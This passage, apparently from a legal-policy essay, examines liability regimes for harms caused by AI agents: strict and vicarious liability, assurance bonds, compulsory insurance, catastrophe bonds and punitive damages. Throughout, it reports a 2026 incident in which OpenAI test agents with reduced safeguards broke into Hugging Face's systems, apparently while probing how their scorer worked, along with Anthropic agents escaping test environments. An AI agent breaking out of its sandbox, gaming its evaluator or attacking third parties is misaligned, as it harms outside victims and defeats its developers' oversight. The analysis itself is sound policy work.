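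The attack on Hugging Face prompted Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, to make a similar proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He relies on developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Juries would no longer need to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

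A judge decides whether an activity qualifies for strict liability. Many states use six factors from the Second Restatement of Torts, an older summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An activity does not have to meet all six.

The judge considers how likely the activity is to cause harm, which depends on what counts as the activity. Anthropic's review found about one break-in for every 23,500 test runs. A single run was therefore quite safe, but a testing programme as large as Anthropic's was likely to produce a break-in eventually. In OpenAI's test, more than half of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a judge who looked only at that test would find a much higher risk.

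Another factor is how serious the harm is likely to be. The known damage from the incidents of 2026 was modest, but agents with the same abilities could shut down a hospital or a power grid. Blasting is subject to strict liability because of the harm it might do to neighbours, even though most blasts hurt nobody.

The risk must also be one that reasonable care cannot eliminate. This gives claimants an awkward choice, because evidence that care would have prevented the harm supports a negligence claim but weakens a strict liability claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway company that had to pay for the clean-up sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented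 the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

OpenAI could argue the same about the July attack. Porcaro calls it a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, but he also points out that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards. That sounds more like carelessness, as does the open internet connection behind Anthropic's break-ins. The better argument for Porcaro's view is that agents keep getting past barriers their developers thought adequate. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* similarly argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

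Courts are less likely to impose strict liability for an activity that many people carry out, which is why ordinary driving is exempt. Millions of people use AI, but Weil argues that only a few companies can afford the computing power to train the most advanced models. *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) supports him. An exterminator pumped cyanide gas into a building, and it leaked into a pharmacy next door and poisoned a man who worked there. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable because few people carried out such fumigation, regardless of how many paid for it.

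The Third Restatement, which the institute published in 2010, includes a comparison more favorable to developers. It treats supplying electricity as common even where one company supplies a whole town, because the wires are everywhere. Courts could treat AI the same way. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous abilities to spread as more companies learn to build them, which would make the activity increasingly common.

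A judge can ask whether a location is suitable for using dynamite, which is more dangerous in a city than in a desert. Physical location matters less for an AI agent, which can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, so a judge might ask instead whether the developer ran the agent on an isolated network or on one connected to the internet.

Finally, the judge weighs the activity's value to the community against its dangers. OpenAI could say that it tested its agents' hacking skills to learn how dangerous the agents were, and that this knowledge benefits the public. Hugging Face could reply that the public would get the same benefit if OpenAI paid for the damage.

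Two further obstacles lie outside the six factors. The first is that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites gun cases in which judges reasoned that the danger came from misuse, not from the sale. This limit would protect a developer that supplied a model to someone else, but probably not OpenAI in July, because it was running the agents itself.

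The more serious obstacle is that the doctrine covers only physical harm to people or property. Porcaro concedes that stolen data and financial losses do not fit easily, though he thinks courts could stretch the doctrine to cover them. Hugging Face could therefore persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing was abnormally dangerous and still recover very little. A strict liability claim looks most promising where a company runs powerful hacking agents itself and they cause physical damage.

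### How foreseeability comes back in

Even strict liability can depend on what people knew beforehand. A tiger's owner is liable even if that tiger has never attacked anyone before, but only because tigers are already known to be dangerous. Courts rely on similar knowledge when they decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous.

The English rule began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the courts made him pay. They held that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for any damage its escape causes. The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

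For more than a century it was unclear whether the damage had to be foreseeable, until *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) settled the question. A tannery near Cambridge used a solvent to degrease animal skins, and until 1976 its workers regularly spilled small amounts. The solvent seeped through the concrete floor into the chalk below and travelled more than a mile to a well that supplied drinking water. The water company discovered the contamination in 1983, after new European standards had made such water unfit to supply, and spent nearly £1 million on another source.

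The trial judge found that a reasonable supervisor at the tannery could have foreseen that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody, but not that small spills would pollute a distant well. The House of Lords decided that *Rylands* applies only if the defendant could have foreseen the relevant type of damage. The tannery therefore owed nothing, although storing large amounts of solvent was the sort of activity the rule covered. If people had known about the danger to groundwater, the tannery would have been liable however carefully it had tried to prevent spills.

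The water company also argued that the tannery should pay for the pollution that continued after the danger became known. The court disagreed because the solvent was by then deep underground and beyond the tannery's control. A developer that published a model for anyone to download could make the same argument, since it cannot recall the copies.

*Rylands* would rarely help victims of AI agents anyway, because it protects interests in land from things that escape from other land. But American law has a similar condition. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" despite reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Foreseeability here is easier to prove than breach in negligence, because developers have warned about their own models so often that they could hardly call the general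 risk unforeseeable. The requirement would still protect a company whose activity nobody had yet recognised as dangerous.

A judge may also ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting in Washington state frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The state's highest court denied strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not because it frightens nervous animals. If courts made AI developers strictly liable because agents can hack computers, a developer could cite *Foster* when its agent caused a different kind of harm.

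A legislature could remove these conditions. The Superfund law, which the US Congress passed in 1980, makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste even if they dumped it lawfully decades earlier, when nobody understood the danger. A law like that would probably have made the tannery pay.

A statute for AI agents would have to name the activity it covers, so that judges would not have to decide whether the activity was abnormally dangerous. It would also have to impose liability even for kinds of harm that no one could have foreseen, and exclude the development-risk defence. Otherwise, judges might apply the traditional limits anyway. To help a company like Hugging Face, it would need to cover the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. It would still need to limit liability for other financial losses, because they can spread widely.

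A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would move US states much of the way towards strict liability. Victims of catastrophic harm would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. They could sue individually or as a class, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers. But the bill would not cover smaller harms, which probably include the break-in at Hugging Face.

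The bill also brings back foreseeability for models that anyone can download. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary, their developers would be strictly liable for five years after release, but only for "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm". This limit is understandable, since a developer has little control over what strangers do with its model. But the first victim of an unforeseeable disaster would have no claim under this part of the bill, even though she would need compensation just as much.

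### Making a company answer for its agent as for an employee

The other legal route is vicarious liability. An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. If courts treated AI agents like employees, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI should have expected the attack or could have prevented it.

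This approach could also cover losses that negligence law leaves out. A company whose salesman defrauds a customer generally has to repay the customer, and the same could apply to an AI sales agent. Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability for AI on the whole but accepts that it has an advantage here. In his example, a shop's AI security agent locks the doors on an innocent customer. The developer did not intend to imprison her, and negligence law generally provides no remedy for careless imprisonment. If a human guard had done it, his employer would have to pay.

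An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee committed, but software is not a person in law and owes nobody a duty, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong. Supporters address this by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post that followed the attack, takes this approach. Whoever deploys a model would answer for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, and a court would ask whether the AI had any intent that the law requires. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself.

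The post extends this to criminal law, which drew the most resistance. One commenter agreed that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bit someone, but thought it "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This objection does not apply to a rule that only makes the deployer pay compensation.

Asking what the law would say about a human works reasonably well for deliberate wrongs. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious, so a court could easily classify an agent that hired a hitman. Carelessness is harder to judge this way, because a model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless. The court could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same model, they will make the same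 errors and the comparison will be useless. For a new kind of accident, a court may have nothing to compare the agent with. For example, a household assistant that controls everything in a home might somehow burn it down, and no human does a comparable job.

An agent can also behave reasonably while its developer does not. Suppose someone asks a model whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the model repeats a wrong answer from a database that its developer supplied. A human assistant who trusted a standard reference work would not have been careless, so the developer would escape vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan finds this absurd, because liability should depend on whether the developer took care over the database. The victim would also need an ordinary negligence claim.

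Employers are also liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, which usually excludes an independent venture not meant to serve the employer's purposes. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger along the way for unrelated reasons. OpenAI could argue that finding out how the scorer worked had nothing to do with the task it had set, and Hugging Face could reply that the agents were trying, misguidedly, to succeed at that task.

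*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) suggests how a court might decide. A drunken sailor, returning to a Coast Guard ship under repair in Brooklyn, turned some wheels that controlled the valves of the floating dry dock. The dock flooded, the ship slid off its supports and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not serving any purpose of the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because damage by a crew member going to or from the ship was a characteristic risk of keeping it there.

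The court still required some foreseeability, but only that sailors might do some damage to the dock, whatever form it took. It did not ask what a careful employer would have guarded against. By this standard OpenAI would probably be liable, because an agent trained and tested to break into computers may well break into the wrong one. A court would be less likely to hold OpenAI liable if the same agent had committed fraud.

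Vicarious liability fits worst when a developer publishes a model and a stranger downloads it. If the model counts as anyone's employee, it is the stranger's, so the stranger would be liable instead of the developer.

### The benefits that developers do not receive

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose an answer about a medicine is worth $100 on average to the person who asks, earns the developer $1 and causes an average of $5 in harm. The public is much better off if the model answers. But a strictly liable developer loses an average of $4 per answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence law, the developer pays nothing if answering was reasonable, so it can let the model answer.

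Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers to address such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. These would keep developers in business, but as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy would not change their decision about any particular answer. In the example, a developer that received a grant of $1 billion a year would still lose $4 every time its model replied. To change the decision, a government would have to pay more than $4 per answer and know which answers deserved it.

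This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a model does, but it is less persuasive when an agent harms a stranger. Someone who asks a model about a medicine gets the benefit along with the risk, whereas Hugging Face got nothing from OpenAI's test. A developer could also prevent its agents from entering other people's computers uninvited without making the agents much less useful.

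Several of Ramakrishnan's examples concern misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a student learns to hack and steals someone's cryptocurrency. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay just because the lessons helped. That seems right, but a strict liability statute could exclude such cases by covering only harmful actions that nobody asked the agent to take.

Some supporters would instead limit strict liability to models with abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan questions where the line would fall. An agent that can attack a power grid on its own would qualify, but the answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or only in simple software. Finding flaws also helps defenders repair them. A legislature could still draw a line, as it does for explosives, but it would have to revise that line often.

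A broader objection is that liability would discourage innovation altogether. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas who favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier argues that liability rules that differ by state would hold back innovation and disadvantage small developers. One of Weil's replies is that liability does not require people to agree beforehand on how large the risks are. If a developer is right that its agents are safe, it will seldom have to pay. This is less reassuring for small companies, since one large claim could ruin them.

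Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability is as necessary as Weil believes. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argued that negligence law is powerless when no available precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself have been careless. Courts have said the same about releasing drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He also quotes a judge in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), who thought cricket should not be played on a ground where it created a substantial risk.

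However, the outcome of that case supports Weil. A batsman hit a ball out of the ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years, so the House of Lords decided that the club had not been careless, and she recovered nothing. Negligence law can deal with a developer that releases a model it knows to be very dangerous, but it does not help someone hurt by a small risk that was reasonable to take. Strict liability is meant to compensate that person.

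### A lawsuit in Florida and proposals in Congress

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms the state attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and a mass shooting. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten claims, including strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation.

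The strict-liability claim in the Florida Attorney General's office's *Complaint* (2026) is that ChatGPT is a defectively designed product, not that AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. The state says that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. It adds that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that ChatGPT would lead to these harms.

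That last allegation fits better in a negligence claim. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court chose to judge designs by what consumers expect, and it criticised the Third Restatement for bringing foreseeability back into strict liability. The state may therefore not need to prove what OpenAI knew, although it has good reason to tell a jury about it. The novelty of the harm even helps the state under the consumer test, because consumers would not have expected a danger they had never heard of.

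A consumer test gives less protection to people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan cites a case that victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing brought against a fertiliser manufacturer, as the bomber had used fertiliser as an explosive. The court dismissed their claim partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Hugging Face would have a further problem because OpenAI never intended to sell the main model in the July attack.

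Proposals in Congress fit the facts of that attack more closely. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

In November, two Democrats and a Republican followed with an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

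Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would suit the Hugging Face case. But unless the final text rules it out, a developer might argue that "liable" means liable under the usual rules, including foreseeability. The final text would also have to say whether it covers purely financial losses. Otherwise, a company in Hugging Face's position could win the argument about fault and still have to pay for its own investigation.

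## The case for securing money before harm occurs

A company that won both arguments would still receive nothing if the developer could not pay. OpenAI can presumably afford to compensate Hugging Face, but after a much larger harm, the victims might win on every legal point and recover only a small fraction of their losses. People who worry about this want developers to set money aside, or find someone else who promises to pay, before an agent starts work.

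### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), showed that this changes how people behave as well as what victims receive. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

Suppose an AI developer has $1 billion, and its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, perhaps by shutting down a power grid.

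Expected harm = 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

Expected liability = 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

If the developer pays only $1 million of an expected $50 million in harm, the other $49 million falls on the victims, so the developer has too little reason to be careful. A precaution that costs $4 million a year and halves the risk would prevent an expected $25 million of harm but save the developer only $500,000, so the developer is better off without it. The developer may also run agents that are not worth the risk. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

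Strict liability suffers more from this problem than negligence does. Suppose another precaution also halves the risk but costs only $800,000. Under strict liability, it again saves the developer $500,000, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the court would require owes nothing, so spending the $800,000 removes the whole $1 million of expected liability. This advantage depends on the developer knowing what a court would require, which is often unclear for a first-of-kind harm.

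The largest AI companies have far more than $1 billion, but the worst harms could far exceed $50 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares such harms with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and doubts that any AI company could pay for an even larger disaster. A company may also be worth much less after a disaster, since customers and investors leave. Weil points out in Noema that a developer facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

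Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require them to secure the money in advance. A policy that covered the full $50 billion would cost at least $50 million a year, and $49 million of that would pay for losses that the developer's victims would otherwise bear.

If $10 billion of the developer's own money were available to victims, its expected liability would rise from $1 million to $10 million. The $4 million precaution would now save it $5 million, so the developer would take it. Victims would receive a fifth of their losses instead of a fiftieth. But they would still bear $40 million of the expected harm, and the developer would still refuse a $10 million precaution that halved the risk.

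### How an assurance bond works

An assurance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company pledges before it starts a risky activity. The company forfeits it if harm occurs or if it cannot show that the activity was safe. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed such bonds for companies whose effect on the environment is uncertain.

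Under their scheme, a company would pay directly for the damage it was known to cause. It would also post a bond equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The money would go into an escrow account, where it would earn interest but the company could not touch it. To get it back, with part of the interest, the company would have to prove that the suspected damage had not occurred or would not occur. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate the people harmed.

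In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) suggested that an existing regulator, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, could hold the bonds, though they saw a case for a completely independent agency. A court-like body would settle disputes about how much to return and when, using the latest independent research on the worst case. The company would bear the burden of proof throughout, but could recover part of the bond as the evidence improved. Costanza and Cornwell preferred this to strict liability alone because the company would feel the cost while still deciding whether to go ahead.

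The same scheme could have applied to OpenAI's test in July. An agency would have estimated the worst damage that escaped agents could do, and OpenAI would have deposited that amount before reducing its models' safeguards. To recover the deposit, OpenAI would have had to show that no agent had damaged anyone else's systems. Because its agents broke into Hugging Face, the agency would have used part of the deposit to pay for the investigation and repairs, if the bond's terms covered those costs.

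The burden of proof matters because victims may not know they have a claim, as Anthropic's break-ins showed. With a bond, the developer has to look for harm to get its money back. It might still hide what it finds, so the agency would need access to the test records.

### Covering a harm that nobody has named

The size of the bond is hard to set for an activity without precedent. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, divides each activity into familiar and new parts. The authority setting the bond can calculate an expected loss for the familiar parts from the frequency and size of past losses. The new parts have no such record, so the authority uses the largest loss anyone can plausibly conjecture. The bond reflects the sum of the two.

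People can often estimate how much damage an agent could do without knowing how it would happen. For example, an agent that controls a warehouse's computers might at worst ruin the stock and close the business for a month. The cause might be a misread message, a conflict with another agent or something no researcher has thought of. If a company posts a bond that it forfeits whenever its agent causes a loss, nobody has to list these causes in advance.

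The wording of the bond therefore matters. Costanza and Perrings would release the money once the company disproved the *suspected* damage. A developer could disprove every suspected harm, get its money back and then cause a harm that nobody had suspected. And if the agency could pay victims only after a court had found the developer negligent, victims would again have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. So victims need a rule that entitles them to the money as well as the bond itself.

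Perrings is mainly interested in what the company would do to reduce its bond. The authority would review the amount regularly and lower it if research ruled out some of the feared losses. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in escrow at 4% interest and could earn 9% by investing the money in its business. The bond costs it $500 million a year. A study that persuades the authority to lower the bond to $6 billion saves $200 million a year, so the developer has a strong reason to pay for the study. Perrings hopes such research would prevent "Thalidomide-type" surprises, although he accepts that some will always remain.

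That would improve on liability rules that give companies a reason to avoid learning about dangers. But the developer benefits from reassuring results, so it may fund the studies most likely to produce them. The authority would need enough expertise to tell whether a study had ruled out a danger or merely failed to find it.

### Idle money, small companies and disputes over release

The bond in this example costs ten times the expected harm of $50 million a year. Costanza and Cornwell thought that the difference in interest would usually be minimal and that others could use the money in the meantime. That seems optimistic for AI developers, which need a great deal of capital. If an authority knew that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000, it would do better to charge the developer $50 million a year and let it keep using its $10 billion.

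The case for a bond is stronger when nobody knows the probability. If the true chance were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and $500 million would no longer look excessive. The developer could also pay a guarantor instead of depositing cash. According to Costanza and Cornwell, guarantors in the construction industry usually charged between 1% and 5% of the bond, which would be $100 million to $500 million here. But those guarantors had long experience of builders who failed to finish a job, and nobody has comparable experience of AI disasters.

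Bonds also favour large companies. Shavell made this objection to any rule that requires a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected damage is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some owners who could easily pay $100,000. Shavell (2005) warned again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may keep out companies with few assets.

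Costanza and Cornwell replied that the purpose of the bond is to prevent a company from leaving the public to pay for damage it cannot cover itself. Small companies could pool their money or choose safer activities. This is a good answer for a start-up that wants to release a powerful hacking agent, but less good for a university laboratory that wants to test one to warn everybody else. A legislature might want to exempt such work if the laboratory kept its agents on an isolated network.

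The hardest problem is deciding when to return the money. OpenAI could try to show that a finished test had harmed nobody, but a developer whose agent has millions of users could not show that the agent would never harm anyone. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot even find all the copies. The authority may keep the money forever if it waits for proof, but if it sets a fixed period, it may return the money shortly before a disaster.

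*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) compares environmental bonds with bonds that workers post as a promise not to shirk, and identifies moral hazard, a shortage of ready money and legal restrictions as limits on both. Moral hazard is the temptation to behave badly when somebody else bears the consequences, and it can affect either party to a bond. An employer who keeps the bond of any worker he accuses of shirking has a reason to make false accusations. An agency that kept forfeited bonds for its own budget would have a similar reason to find that an AI developer had not proved its case. Paying the money to victims or the treasury would reduce that temptation, as would having an independent body hear disputes.

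### Compulsory insurance

Insurance ties up less money than a bond because an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies, as long as the disasters do not all happen at once. In theory, insurance also fully solves the judgment-proof problem. If the developer had to insure against the full $50 billion, it would pay a premium of at least $50 million. The $4 million precaution would reduce that premium by $25 million, so the developer would take it.

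Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Otherwise, the insurer will charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes a precaution, and a fully insured developer has nothing to gain by taking it. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance could then make a company less careful than if it had no insurance and could lose its own assets. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it is harder to check whether a developer investigates odd behaviour in its test runs.

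*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring only the few developers of the most advanced models to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophic risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the proposed requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because that insurer would probably accept whatever risks its parent wanted to take. The article suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power operators did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends a mutual, through which the leading AI companies would in effect insure one another. These companies know more about each other's technology than an ordinary insurer does, and they would have a reason to object if one of them was careless.

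*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommended compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. By February 2026, Weil was proposing that the amount of insurance increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him. This rule would be easier to apply to new harms than one based on a list of disasters, because a regulator can measure how well a model hacks without predicting what it will hack.

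An insurer has to know what kinds of harm it is promising to pay for, but not exactly how they will happen. A policy against "failure of critical infrastructure" would cover a blackout that an agent caused in an unheard-of way, but not a disaster outside the policy's categories. A liability policy would also normally pay only if the developer was legally liable, so the victim of a first-of-kind harm might still have to show that somebody should have foreseen it.

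### Catastrophe bonds

Unlike an assurance bond, which the company funds, a catastrophe bond raises money from investors. They receive regular payments but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. A separate company would hold investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors each year for taking the risk of losing that money if a specified catastrophe occurred. The price would depend partly on an independent index of safety practices, so a careless developer would pay more. Governments could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover.

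The article estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want an extra four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the money held each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, which would cover at most 1% of a $50 billion disaster. The article projects that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most a tenth of such a disaster.

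Each bond also has to define what counts as a disaster. Investors could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow, or when losses across the industry pass a set level. They could also pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a specified amount of resources. AI Frontiers suggests combining these triggers, so that a measurable event would put the money in escrow and a court would then confirm who was liable.

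Catastrophe bonds pay out when a measurable event occurs, and defining that event is a serious obstacle for a new kind of harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that the market for AI catastrophe bonds has not formed because there is no accepted trigger. An outage at an AI provider, for example, may not correspond closely to its customers' losses. A trigger based on the size of the losses would fit an unforeseen disaster better, but somebody would still have to show that AI caused them.

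*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) makes a related proposal that concentrates on the unpredictable behaviour of existing systems. Each developer would define the event that triggers payment before selling the bond. Investors who found the definition too vague or too narrow could demand a higher return or refuse to buy. This might produce better definitions than a regulator could write, but investors are happy with a narrow trigger that is unlikely to cost them money, whereas victims of unexpected harm need a broad one.

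*Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that catastrophe bonds could raise a lot of money but notes that they are expensive because investors have to deposit the full amount. It also argues that the bonds cannot replace the standards, inspections and risk assessments that insurers need, because without these, investors who know much less than the developer would be guessing at the risk.

### Making the rest of the industry pay

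Friedman proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it in full, the other leading developers should have to cover the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from the size of its models, the computing power it used and its revenue from AI. He bases the idea on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

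In the example, suppose four other developers could each pay $10 billion. Victims would then have $41 billion available instead of $1 billion. The developer that took the risk would still have an expected liability of only $1 million, but the other four would have a combined expected liability of $40 million. The $4 million precaution would save those four $20 million, so they would have good reason to insist that the first developer take it, or even to pay for it themselves. Friedman thinks developers might agree on safety standards and share tools that make models safer.

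Nobody has to define the harm in advance, because the other companies pay whenever the damages exceed a certain amount, whatever caused them. But Friedman acknowledges that his proposal depends on ordinary liability law. If a court excuses the first developer because nobody could have foreseen the harm, the others owe nothing either.

The scheme might also encourage the first developer to rely on its competitors. Friedman would mainly address this by making it spend everything it has before they contribute, though he would consider exceptions if its collapse would make other dangers worse. Another weakness is that the measures he mentions for his formula reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. The money may also not be available unless the companies set it aside beforehand. AI Frontiers expects that a disaster large enough to trigger its bonds would also make AI shares fall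 sharply, which would leave the other four with less to contribute when victims needed it.

A no-fault fund would compensate victims without relying on liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses such schemes as a way to compensate people harmed by AI agents quickly, without deciding who was to blame. If the fund covered any loss that an agent caused, the first victim of a new kind of harm would have as good a claim as later victims. The fund would do less than liability to prevent harm unless careless developers paid more into it.

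### Charging for a disaster in a smaller case

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of harms too large to insure before those harms occur. Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter. Under Weil's version, a developer that caused a smaller accident would also pay for the catastrophic risk it took.

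The developer in the example leaves $49 million of expected harm to its victims. Suppose that its agents also have a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident that it can pay for. The court would divide the uncollectable loss by that probability:

$49 million ÷ 0.10 = $490 million

The developer now faces a 10% chance of paying $490 million, an expected cost of $49 million. Adding its $1 million of expected liability for the disaster itself brings the total to $50 million, the full expected harm. The developer can then decide how careful to be as if it were able to pay for all the harm.

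The calculation works only if the smaller accident is fairly likely. If its probability were 1%, the award would have to be $4.9 billion, and a developer with $1 billion could not pay that either. In this example, the developer could pay the award only if the probability were at least 4.9%. The court would also have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that had never happened.

Weil would allow such an award only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Fixing a household assistant that misreads doses would probably do little to prevent an attack on a power grid. The break-in at Hugging Face is a much better candidate, because stronger barriers around the agents would have made both a small break-in and a disastrous one less likely.

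*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by Weil, says that current American law greatly limits punitive damages, which he wants to make more widely available. Courts usually award them only for malice or recklessness, which is hard to show when a harm surprised everyone. Many states also cap the amount.

The US Constitution sets further limits on punitive damages, which a state legislature cannot remove. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that people are entitled to fair notice of how severely the law may punish them, an argument close to the one behind qualified immunity. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, a court that followed this guideline could add about $90 million in punitive damages, far less than the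 $490 million that the formula requires.

The Court lets judges consider harm that might have happened but did not. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that this means harm to the person suing, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of a $50 billion disaster would be outside the case, so Weil's proposal would probably need a change in constitutional doctrine, or a fine or tax that serves the same purpose without a private lawsuit.

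Another objection is that a disaster may happen without a smaller accident first. An agent might cause no trouble until it gained access to something important, and the disaster would then be the first case to reach a court. Weil concedes that developers might also work hard to eliminate the small accidents that act as warnings while doing little about the catastrophic risk. His main safeguard is to give the most weight to accidents closely connected to that risk. The incidents of 2026 show that smaller accidents sometimes come first. But even if a court had made a developer pay $490 million for one of them, the money would have gone to the earlier claimant, and the victims of the later disaster would still need a bond, an insurer or a fund to pay them.

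## Whether harms that look unprecedented were foreseeable

Supporters of these positions disagree about fairness and about four questions of fact: whether harms that look new were foreseeable, whether the first defendants usually escape liability, whether liability for unknown risks makes companies more careful, and whether anyone can price such risks in advance. The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the first question because OpenAI called it unprecedented, while OpenAI's critics say that people in the industry had expected something like it for years.

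### Why the attack looked new

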